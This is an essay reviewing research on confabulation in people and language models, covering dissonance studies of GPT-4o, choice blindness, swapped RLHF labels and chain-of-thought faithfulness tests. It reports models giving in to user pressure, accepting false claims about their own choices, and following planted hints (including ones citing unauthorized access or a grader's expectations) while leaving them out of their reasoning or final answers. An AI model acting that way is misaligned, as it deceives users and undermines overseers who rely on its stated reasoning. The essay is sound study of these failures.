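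In some of the 900 conversations in a second study, researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In others, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they already had plenty of one kind and needed the other. Compared with the control essays, writing a favourable essay raised its ratings by 0.95 standard deviations without a choice and 1.24 with a nominal one. Writing an unfavourable essay lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09, respectively. The offer of a choice strengthened the effect in both directions, but the effect without a choice was about three quarters as large.

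Lehr and colleagues say that a language model should be unaffected by whether it has a choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, but deny that this implies consciousness. To check whether offering a choice had simply produced better essays, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate them. Controlling for its ratings hardly changed the result.

But only the prompts that offered a choice also included an explanation that the researchers had too many essays of one kind and would find the other more useful, which could have affected the ratings. A better control would include the same explanation and then order GPT-4o to write the essay.

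Lehr and colleagues also describe the effects as enormous compared with those in people. Their measure divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the ratings. In a human experiment, much of the spread comes from differences of opinion between people, but here it came from one model answering the same prompts repeatedly. If a model's answers vary little, even a small change in its average rating will look enormous on this scale.

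### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study but sometimes supplied the essay themselves. GPT-4o's ratings still moved toward the essay's position, whether they used the ordinary chat interface, OpenAI's API, or a single message containing the whole exchange. A person who reads someone else's essay may be persuaded by it, but dissonance can't explain the change because she has done nothing that conflicts with her beliefs.

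This is strong evidence against dissonance as the explanation for the basic effect. It is weaker evidence about the role of choice, because Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the second study. They argue that small changes in a prompt often have large and unintuitive effects on language models, and that Lehr and colleagues haven't shown that offering a choice is any different.

Models can treat text differently depending on whose it is supposed to be. Gemma's bias, for example, disappeared when a prompt attributed its answer to another model. Cummins and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from a user's. They reason that both become part of the same context, but so does any statement of who wrote the text. Whether that statement matters probably depends on the task, and a full-length essay may influence a model's ratings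 so much that its authorship makes little difference.

In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. This answers the charge that they had treated GPT-4o as a person. But the claim also assumes that people behave in the way GPT-4o is supposed to mimic, and it is unclear whether they do. Lehr and colleagues also present new data, which they say invalidate the evidence against them.

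### The human effect in 39 laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of the essay experiment so far, with 4,898 students recruited by 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The design was based on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which found a very large effect with ten people in each group.

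Most participants in the new study wrote arguments for raising tuition fees. An experimenter first reminded some of them that they could refuse, and simply told the others to begin. A third group was also free to refuse but wrote about other policies the university should look into. Most laboratories had measured students' attitudes at least a week earlier, so the researchers could calculate how much each student's attitude had changed.

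| | Essay for the policy, free to refuse | Essay for the policy, told to write | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Rise in support for the policy (9-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Writing in favour of the policy made students support it slightly more, but the reminder that they could refuse made no detectable difference. The students had noticed the reminder, since they reported feeling much freer. The result was the same when the researchers left out people who hadn't followed the instructions, and it didn't vary significantly between laboratories.

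The essay's effect might still be due to dissonance, since the students who wrote in favour of higher fees felt more conflicted than those who wrote a neutral essay. But they may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Among students who were free to refuse, those who felt more conflicted ended up supporting higher fees less, whereas dissonance should have made them more supportive. This doesn't rule out dissonance, because students who strongly opposed higher fees would probably have felt more conflicted and been harder to persuade.

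Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, respond to two groups of critics who gave reasons why choice might matter after all. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones had objected that students in the low-choice group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. That would leave little difference between the groups. Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer, but the researchers had still interpreted their results as supporting the theory.

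The objection also holds only if even moderate freedom is enough to produce full dissonance. If dissonance kept increasing with freedom, students who felt about two points freer should have changed their attitudes more.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, rather than by group. Students who had written for the policy moved towards it only if they reported high freedom. Sleegers and colleagues reply that this is a correlation. A student who hates higher fees may feel she had no real choice about writing the essay, and may also be hard to persuade.

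The experiment supports that reply. Students received the reminder at random, regardless of their opinions, and it made them feel freer. If feeling free caused the change in attitude that Pauer and colleagues found, the students who got the reminder should have changed at least somewhat more than those who didn't, but the two groups changed by almost the same amount.

Most of the earlier essay studies that Sleegers and colleagues list had fewer than 30 people per condition. The replication had over a thousand, so it deserves more weight on whether choice matters in this kind of experiment. These findings don't refute cognitive dissonance, which researchers have tested in other ways, and Sleegers and colleagues don't claim that they do.

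### What "humanlike" could mean here

Lehr and colleagues thought the choice effect was the most humanlike part of GPT-4o's behaviour. They called the large shift without a choice "atypical" of people and suggested it might come from how language models predict text. In the replication, however, people also changed their attitudes when they had no choice, and offering them one made no difference. GPT-4o's shift without a choice therefore resembles the behaviour of people in the replication, but its choice effect does not.

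GPT-4o resembles the people described in psychology textbooks. Its training data probably included many accounts of this experiment, nearly all of which say that people change their attitudes more when they feel free to refuse. Lehr and colleagues used standard wording from human dissonance studies, so GPT-4o may have reproduced the published result. This is compatible with their suggestion that the effect is mimicry rooted in language, but GPT-4o would be mimicking what psychologists have written about people rather than people themselves.

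Researchers could check this by offering GPT-4o the same choice in a setting that doesn't resemble a psychology experiment. For example, a client might ask for a speech about an invented politician and either let GPT-4o choose which of two speeches to draft or assign it one. If the effect of choice depends on the familiar wording of such experiments, it should shrink or disappear in this setting.

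## Defending a choice one did not make

The students really had written the essays on tuition fees that changed their opinions. In other experiments, researchers have credited people with choices they never made and asked them to explain those choices. Many people do so without objecting, an effect called choice blindness. The researcher knows what each person really chose, so if someone explains why she picked a photograph she in fact turned down, her reason can't have produced her choice.

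### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards, waited for the participant to point to one, then laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, participants picked up the card and explained why they had chosen it.

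On three of the fifteen trials, each card had a second card behind it showing the other face. After the participant chose a face, the experimenter slid her the card hidden behind it and covered the original with his sleeve. She picked up the face she had just rejected, about two seconds after last seeing the one she preferred.

Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. The researchers then asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped faces, which raised the total to 26% at most. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Before explaining the trick, the researchers asked people who had noticed nothing about a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces, and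 84% said they would have spotted the change.

Some of the participants' reasons applied only to the photo they were holding. A participant who had picked a blonde woman but was holding a photo of a dark-haired one might cite the dark hair as the reason for the choice, which is confabulation if the participant believes it. Other reasons applied only to the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photo looked solemn. The rest were too general to assign to either face. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them as detailed, emotional and confident as the ordinary ones. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of explanations.

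Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for subtler differences in a new set of explanations from 80 people. Using word counts and a statistical measure of meaning, they compared 163 explanations of unnoticed swaps with 228 ordinary ones and again found very few differences. The 2005 paper raises the possibility that most ordinary explanations are confabulated too.

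The similarity between explanations of swapped and actual choices doesn't show that ordinary explanations are also wrong. Suppose a man usually picks faces with big eyes, and both women in a pair have them. He will say "I like big eyes" whichever card he receives. This is a true account of his choice if he receives the card he picked, and a false one if he receives the other. To test ordinary explanations, researchers need to know what caused the choices, as Nisbett and Wilson did in an experiment with stockings.

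### Arguing for the opposite opinion

Most people don't care much which of two strangers is better looking. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick on moral opinions. They approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles, and the other half rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism.

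The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on its first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to the board and came off the page, revealing reversed versions of the statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three ratings, two of which had the opposite meaning.

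Participants immediately corrected 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed opinions on current issues. Most (69%) accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original opinion so clearly that three independent raters all agreed on which side they were taking. People with stronger opinions corrected more of the reversals, but even when they had given an extreme rating of 1 or 9, they missed almost a third.

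Participants had some grounds to trust the page, since they had made the ratings themselves and had no reason to suspect that the statements had changed. Those who objected usually said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But they could also have checked the page against their current opinion about monitoring email. Many may have seen good arguments on both sides and had no firm opinion.

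Hall and colleagues point out that this result fits poorly with theories that people judge moral questions by gut feeling and find reasons afterwards. The reasons did come afterwards here, but if a gut feeling had produced the original rating, the reversed statement should have felt wrong.

### Why detection rates differ so much

Other researchers have found very different detection rates. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the face experiment on a computer in Singapore and had participants type their reasons. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked people to rate the likeability of various faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings moved by three points. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice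 Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) had adolescents choose between classroom chairs and younger children choose between toys.

| What people judged | What the researchers changed | Noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards | The photograph | 13% |
| Faces on a screen | The photograph | 17% |
| How likeable a face was | The rating, by three points | 41% |
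| Moral principles | The meaning of the statement | 34% |
| Current moral issues | The meaning of the statement | 49% |
| Classroom chairs (ages 11 to 16) | The picture of the chair | about 10% |
| Toys (ages 7 to 10) | The toy | 51% to 63% |

Making the choice matter more didn't necessarily help people notice the swap. Sauerland and colleagues told some of the adolescents that their headmaster would take their choice of chair into account, and these students noticed the swap no more often than the others. A clear memory of the facts seems to help more. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) describes a study in which people answered questions about rules they had broken in the past and missed only 10% of the changes to their answers. In experiments with filmed crimes, at most 6% of witnesses failed to notice when researchers swapped the suspect they had picked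 for a different one. But people who had to recognize strangers they had chatted with briefly missed 41% of changes.

The table also leaves out what people said later. Only about 10% of the adolescents objected to the wrong chair at the time, but more than half identified the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. In Taya and colleagues' study, 12 of the 32 participants reported a swap while choosing, and another 12 mentioned a problem with the pictures when the researchers asked about the task. Some of the later reports may have been guesses, but some people had probably noticed the swap and said nothing at the time.

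### Does the false choice last?

Explaining a swapped choice can make people like it more, at least briefly. Taya and colleagues had participants rate each face about six minutes after choosing and again about two weeks later. They measured how much higher people rated the face they had really chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's ratings. These are the averages for the 25 people who completed both sets of ratings:

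| | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose but gave no reasons | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Gave reasons for the chosen face | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Gave reasons for the rejected face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On average, people still preferred the face they had really chosen, but explaining why they had supposedly chosen the other one roughly halved that preference. This effect was gone two weeks later, though a small effect could have gone undetected with only 25 people. Taya and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments may have exaggerated the change in preferences because people always rated the supposedly chosen face first. A habit of giving the first face a higher score could have produced the result.

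The effect on memories of an event may be stronger. Stille and colleagues showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and secretly altered three of each person's answers about it, such as whether one of the kidnappers wore a cap. Most people who accepted an altered answer later changed their account of the film to match, while few people in the control condition changed theirs. This may be partly reasonable, because a witness who no longer remembers the cap clearly should give some weight to an answer she believes she gave just after seeing the film.

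People who miss a change may still remember their original answer. Sagana and colleagues told participants that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals. Participants gave the exact original rating for 52% of the changes they had noticed and 43% of those they had missed, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the altered rating only 3% of the time. Most of those who had accepted an altered rating could still give roughly the original one, usually to within a point, though they may have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings.

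### Noticing and saying nothing

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice, without reporting it, when a picture they chose is swapped for one they rejected. Of the 64 participants, 41 chose between colour photographs and 23 between black-and-white faces. Each person made 30 choices on a computer, and after eight of them the screen showed the rejected picture for five seconds before the person had to explain the choice. An eye tracker measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the swaps and asked participants to identify the pairs involved.

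With colour photographs, people reported 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified 115 of the 138 they hadn't reported, or 83%, and seldom picked pairs that the researchers hadn't swapped. Ten people had reported no swaps at the time, but they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant had said "Huh? I did not choose that" when a swapped picture appeared, then given reasons for choosing it. People who reported only some of their swaps often said they had first blamed a mistaken key press or a fault in the program.

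The pupil measurements support these accounts. In both experiments, participants' pupils were wider after a swap than after an ordinary choice, whether or not they reported the swap. In the first experiment, pupil size distinguished swapped trials from ordinary ones 66% of the time but couldn't distinguish reported swaps from unreported ones.

These results considerably weaken the claim that people lack access to their own choices. The claim depends on silence meaning that a person didn't notice the swap, but someone who notices and says nothing still knows what she chose. If she then makes up a reason for the other picture because she thinks the experiment requires it, she isn't confabulating, since she doesn't believe the reason.

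But people can know what they chose without knowing why. The manager who hired Ruth will remember doing so, and would object if Owen were given the job instead, but she may be wrong that Ruth's budget skills decided it. Grassi and colleagues' results show that people often remember their choices, but don't establish whether people can explain them.

There is also little evidence on the most important trials, the swaps that participants neither reported nor identified later. In the photograph experiment, the researchers had usable pupil recordings for only 16 of these swaps, from 11 people. Pupils were only slightly wider on these trials than after ordinary choices, and the difference could easily be due to chance. So few recordings can't show whether these people had missed the swap. Grassi and colleagues also found no difference in pupil size between reported and unreported swaps, but they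 acknowledge that some of these comparisons had too few trials to detect one.

With faces, participants' pupils widened significantly after swaps that they neither reported nor identified later. The participants may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, since they later failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported aloud. But pupils might also respond to a mismatch that a person isn't aware of.

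The test of memory has its own weakness, because people can correctly identify a swap later without having noticed it at the time. Someone who sees a pair again may remember explaining the picture on the left, realize that she prefers the one on the right, and infer that the researchers swapped them. Grassi and colleagues accept that such inferences could have affected their results. They probably can't explain all of the results, because 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the changes before the researchers revealed them.

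It isn't clear how far this applies to the original card trick. People readily suspect a computer of making mistakes, but they have little reason to suspect that a card slid across a table has been swapped. Johansson and colleagues also gave people a chance to say they had noticed after explaining the trick, and still counted at most 26% of the swaps as detected. Grassi and colleagues reply that people may be even more reluctant to speak up to an experimenter sitting opposite them, because that would amount to accusing him of cheating.

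Sauerland and colleagues found that adolescents with a greater need for approval were no less likely to report a swap. But a questionnaire about approval wouldn't identify people who kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. People can also be too ready to reject an outcome. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports that people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action, apparently because they relied more on what they remembered doing than on what they preferred.

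Repeated swaps also raise the detection rate. Only 10 of Grassi and colleagues' 41 participants (24%) reported the first swapped photograph, which is much closer to the rate in the early studies than the overall 56% is. People probably do miss some swaps, especially of unfamiliar faces, but the 87% that Johansson's participants let pass likely overstates how many they miss.

### People who rate AI responses

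Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people making such choices would notice if their chosen response was swapped for the other one. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs. For four of these pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify their choice.

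Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had chosen a response that explained how the name "morning star" linked Lucifer with the planet Venus, but then defended the alternative, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate information".

Wu also had language models compare each justification with the two responses, and checked their classifications by hand:

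| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the response the person really chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 justifications with details from the swapped response clearly show people inventing reasons to fit it. The 69 with details from the original suggest that people remembered their choice, or even that they hadn't read the new page carefully. Grassi and colleagues would have counted an explicit reference to the original choice as a report of the swap. By that standard, Wu's detection rate could be as high as 43.5%. Nine people who hadn't objected to any of their four swaps also described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

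Wu then examined what swapped labels would do to a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices to give each response a score. Standard reward models treat the difference between two scores as the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. If people prefer A to B with probability p, but a share s of the labels is the wrong way round, A will appear to win with probability

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

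Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time. With correct labels, the reward model's scores for A and B should differ by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, A appears to win 74% of the time and the difference falls by about half, to 1.05. The reward model still ranks A above B, so a test that only counts correct rankings will show little damage.

Wu found roughly this pattern. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average difference between scores for one reward model, and swapping 33% halved it for another. But swapping 10% lowered the first model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When he swapped half the labels, p′ was 0.5 whatever people preferred, so the reward model was necessarily no better than chance at picking the best of up to 64 responses.

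Choice blindness doesn't itself put wrong labels in the data. Wu's participants clicked on the response they preferred before he swapped it, so a normal system would have recorded their choice correctly. But his results suggest that written justifications are a poor safeguard against wrong labels. If a software fault reversed some labels and the company asked its annotators to justify them, many would defend the wrong response.

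### Telling a model that it chose the other one

Developers can also use language models instead of people as judges. Wu gave fifteen models the same kind of comparison and asked each to choose a response and justify its choice. He then replied as if the model had made the opposite choice, for example "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to say more about why that response was stronger.

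Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 first called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. When Wu told the model that it had preferred A, it praised A for directly addressing the user's request. Models were more likely to accept the false claim when their original choice disagreed with the human label. Wu treats such disagreement as a sign of a weak preference.

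In another condition, the models' first reply gave their choice without a justification. DeepSeek-R1 was an extreme case, accepting the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six almost always objected with or without their earlier reasoning.

Wu concludes that some models detect the false claim by matching it against their earlier text rather than by monitoring themselves. But that text may be the only record a model has of its choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that when researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten options, its later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated a specific secret choice, the model assigned it about 99.9% probability. A model that rereads its earlier answer to find out what it chose is therefore using the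 right evidence.

DeepSeek-R1 could still read its first answer when the justification was removed, so the missing text doesn't fully explain why it gave in so often. A long argument for B may make "your preference for A" look more obviously wrong. R1 may also have registered the contradiction and treated the message as a request to argue for A, much as some of Grassi and colleagues' participants thought the swaps were part of the task. Researchers could check by asking the model neutrally, in a copy of the conversation, which response it had chosen first. If it answered "B" there but defended A in the original, that would be equivalent to a person noticing a swap without reporting it.

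Most of the models gave in to open pressure. Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen, said he thought the other was much better, and suggested it reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. (He excluded the other two because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false claim.) This behavior looks like the excessive weight that Gemma gave to opposing advice. It isn't choice blindness, because the model had no false claim to detect. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may give in less often.

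### A word the model did not choose

In the card trick, Johansson's participants held a false record of their choice and could check it only against their memory, whereas the models in Wu's test had a true record in front of them and only the user's description of it was false. The participants would have been in the models' position if they could have watched a video of themselves pointing at the other card.

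A closer equivalent is to change the model's own answer in the transcript, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma's answers about even numbers. But Gemma could correct a substituted answer by solving the problem again, without any trace of its original answer.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into a Claude model's reply, such as "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting, and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he repeated the test but also added the concept of bread to the model's activations at a point before the inserted word, the model tended to accept the word as intended and could make up a reason for having said it.

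The visible text was the same in both versions, so rereading it can't account for the difference. Before a model produces a word, its activations contain information about what it is likely to say, and they remain available when it processes later text. Lindsey's result suggests that the model compared the inserted word with this earlier state. A simpler possibility is that the added concept made "bread" seem more relevant to the conversation, and so easier to justify. Even if the model consults its earlier state, it probably does so unreliably. Wu notes that the best models in Lindsey's paper detected concepts that researchers had added to their activations only about 20% of the time.

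This is closer to a person's memory of a choice than rereading a transcript is. A model with a false trace of "bread" may accept the wrong word, just as a person who poorly remembers the face she picked may accept the wrong card. But a person may notice the switch without mentioning it, so researchers have to ask her again later or measure her pupils. With a model, they can change the transcript, the user's claim and the activations separately, and see which change makes it disown the choice.

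## Explanations that leave out what caused the answer

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report that the position of clothes influenced shoppers' choices, but shoppers left this out when explaining them. The researchers discovered the effect partly by accident, after trying without success to influence shoppers through the smell of the clothes.

In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

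Another of their experiments had a proper comparison group. Students memorized pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the share of students giving the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

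About half of the students who gave the expected answers would have given them without the cue, so "my mother uses Tide" may have been a complete explanation for some of them. The researchers could estimate how many students the cue had influenced, but could not tell which ones.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices as an outsider would, by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice. In another experiment, students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported.

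### What the stockings don't prove

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) argues that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced them. People tend to examine a row of goods from left to right. If a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the one before, she will end up with the rightmost of four identical pairs. Position affects only the order in which she looks. Similarly, someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one hasn't chosen it because it was Thursday.

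This rule explains the denials better than it explains the reasons people gave. A shopper who follows it learns only that the last pair is no worse than the others, which doesn't justify calling it the best. A published commentary on Newell and Shanks raises the question of why the shoppers didn't report the rule, and suggests that the experiment invited confabulation. Because the stockings were identical, there was no good reason to find, and any reason people gave would be wrong. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how well introspection works when there are good reasons to find.

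*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the philosophical objection that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Even if this objection succeeds, the explanations people give can still mislead. The manager's memo about Ruth is supposed to tell the personnel department what decided the matter, so it is misleading if the deciding factor was a shared university, whether or not the manager could have discovered this by introspection.

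Later evidence is against Nisbett and Wilson's other claim, that people explain their own behaviour no better than observers do. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality, then say how much weight they had given each. The average correlation between these reported weights and the actual weights, inferred from their choices, was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between films, it was 0.57.

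Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy did worse than the person who made them, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So people apparently know something about their own choices that they can't get from watching themselves or from general theories about what people like.

But all nine attributes were on the screen, and each was an obvious thing to care about. The study didn't introduce any influence that participants wouldn't think of as a reason. A person may know that she cares twice as much about the kitchen as about the traffic without knowing that she favours whichever home she sees last.

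### Planting a cause in the prompt

Researchers can plant a cue in a language model's prompt to influence its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method in 2023. Turpin and colleagues used cues such as a pattern in the positions of the answers, or an authority's opinion. The models' answers shifted towards those the cues suggested, but their chains of thought didn't mention the cues.

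In the hint test, researchers ask the same model the same question with and without a hint, and the model has no memory of the other attempt. They can therefore identify which individual answers changed, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate how many changed in a group.

Following a hint can be reasonable. A professor's opinion is evidence about the answer to a question in her field, whereas a stocking's position on the right of a table is not evidence of its quality. The test detects a chain of thought that attributes the answer to other considerations when the hint changed it.

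Young reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models without reasoning training seem to acknowledge hints even less often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested seven cues and found that R1 mentioned the cue in 0% to 59% of the answers it had switched, depending on the cue. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, the range was 0% to 7%.

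Young ran a larger test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always favoured a wrong option. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, then classified the chains in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain presented the answer as depending on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said", and three other models judged only the chains where it found none.

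| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
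| Someone found this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor's row, the rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model might write that a professor favours B, write that it will check this independently, and then argue for B without crediting her for the answer. Chains like this would explain why the phrase search found acknowledgement in almost every chain and Claude found it in only about half.

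The figures for individual models depend just as much on the judging method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time when Claude was the judge and 94.8% by the other method. Chen and colleagues had reported 39%. Young thinks his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous, and the model may have changed since. With Claude as the judge, the twelve models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and size explained very little of the difference.

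The hint may not have caused the switch in some of the chains that didn't acknowledge it. A model that is nearly undecided between two options can switch after any small change to the prompt. Young's sixth hint only moved the target option to the top of the list, and 186 switches to that option followed. If about as many of the 650 switches after the hint about an earlier conversation happened by chance, they would make up over a quarter of the total. But even if none of the chains behind those chance switches acknowledged the hint, only about half of the remaining chains did.

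Young also searched for hint-related words in the reasoning and in the final answer a user would see. On average, they appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He calls this suppression, but a final answer may simply leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

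Models may also be more likely to mention a hint that conflicts with their reasoning. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### One question, three kinds of response

If a model's chain of thought argues for the hinted option without mentioning the hint, the model might have chosen that option anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, test whether the hint changed the answer by comparing the model's answer without the hint, its answer with the hint, and the option the hint favours.

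Suppose researchers ask a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Jupiter, (B) Mars, (C) Venus or (D) Saturn. Without a hint, the model correctly answers A. The researchers then add a hint that an expert favours one of the options.

| Category | Answer without a hint | Expert's option | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | D | D |
| Resistant | A | D | A |
| Aligned | A | A | A |

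If the model switched to C after a hint for D, its response would fit none of the categories, but this is uncommon.

In the motivated case, the model might write that Saturn is a gas giant, that gas giants spin quickly, and that a day on Saturn lasts less than eleven hours. All of this is true, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the model had chosen Jupiter when nobody mentioned an expert.

A "motivated" response can be correct. If the model had wrongly chosen Saturn by itself and the expert's hint had moved it to Jupiter, that response would also count as motivated. The hint might have influenced an "aligned" response too, by supporting an answer the model would have given without it.

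Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with a hint for every option. The models resisted hints most on algebra problems and followed them much more on common-sense questions, where a wrong option is easier to defend.

The most effective hint was an answer that appeared to come from the model itself. The researchers inserted a reply in which the model seemed to have already answered, then added a user message asking it to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. An expert's opinion was less effective, and a metadata tag was the least effective.

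In Young's experiment, by contrast, telling a model that it had chosen an option in an earlier conversation changed fewer answers than any other written hint. Perhaps a model gives less weight to a user's claim about its past answers than to a reply shown as its own in the transcript. That would fit Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma stuck with a visible answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

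The wording of the instructions could also explain the difference. With the other hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin told the model to think step by step. With the inserted answer, they asked it to explain its reasoning, which sounds like a request to defend an answer it had supposedly just given. Using the same instruction with every hint would show how much of the effect comes from presenting the answer as the model's own.

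### Traces of the hint inside the model

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes to identify motivated responses from the models' activations, excluding chains of thought that mentioned an expert, a hint or metadata. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes could distinguish responses that would be motivated from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82.

They also compared how well the probes and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, could tell motivated responses from aligned ones. GPT-5-nano read the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well, and probes applied at the end did better.

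Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a model may commit to the hinted answer early and then justify it. They cite 2025 Anthropic research as evidence that language models can plan ahead while writing. But a probe could also succeed by detecting how little the model knows. If the model has only a vague idea how fast the planets spin, an expert's hint will probably sway it, and a probe could predict this before the model has settled on an answer.

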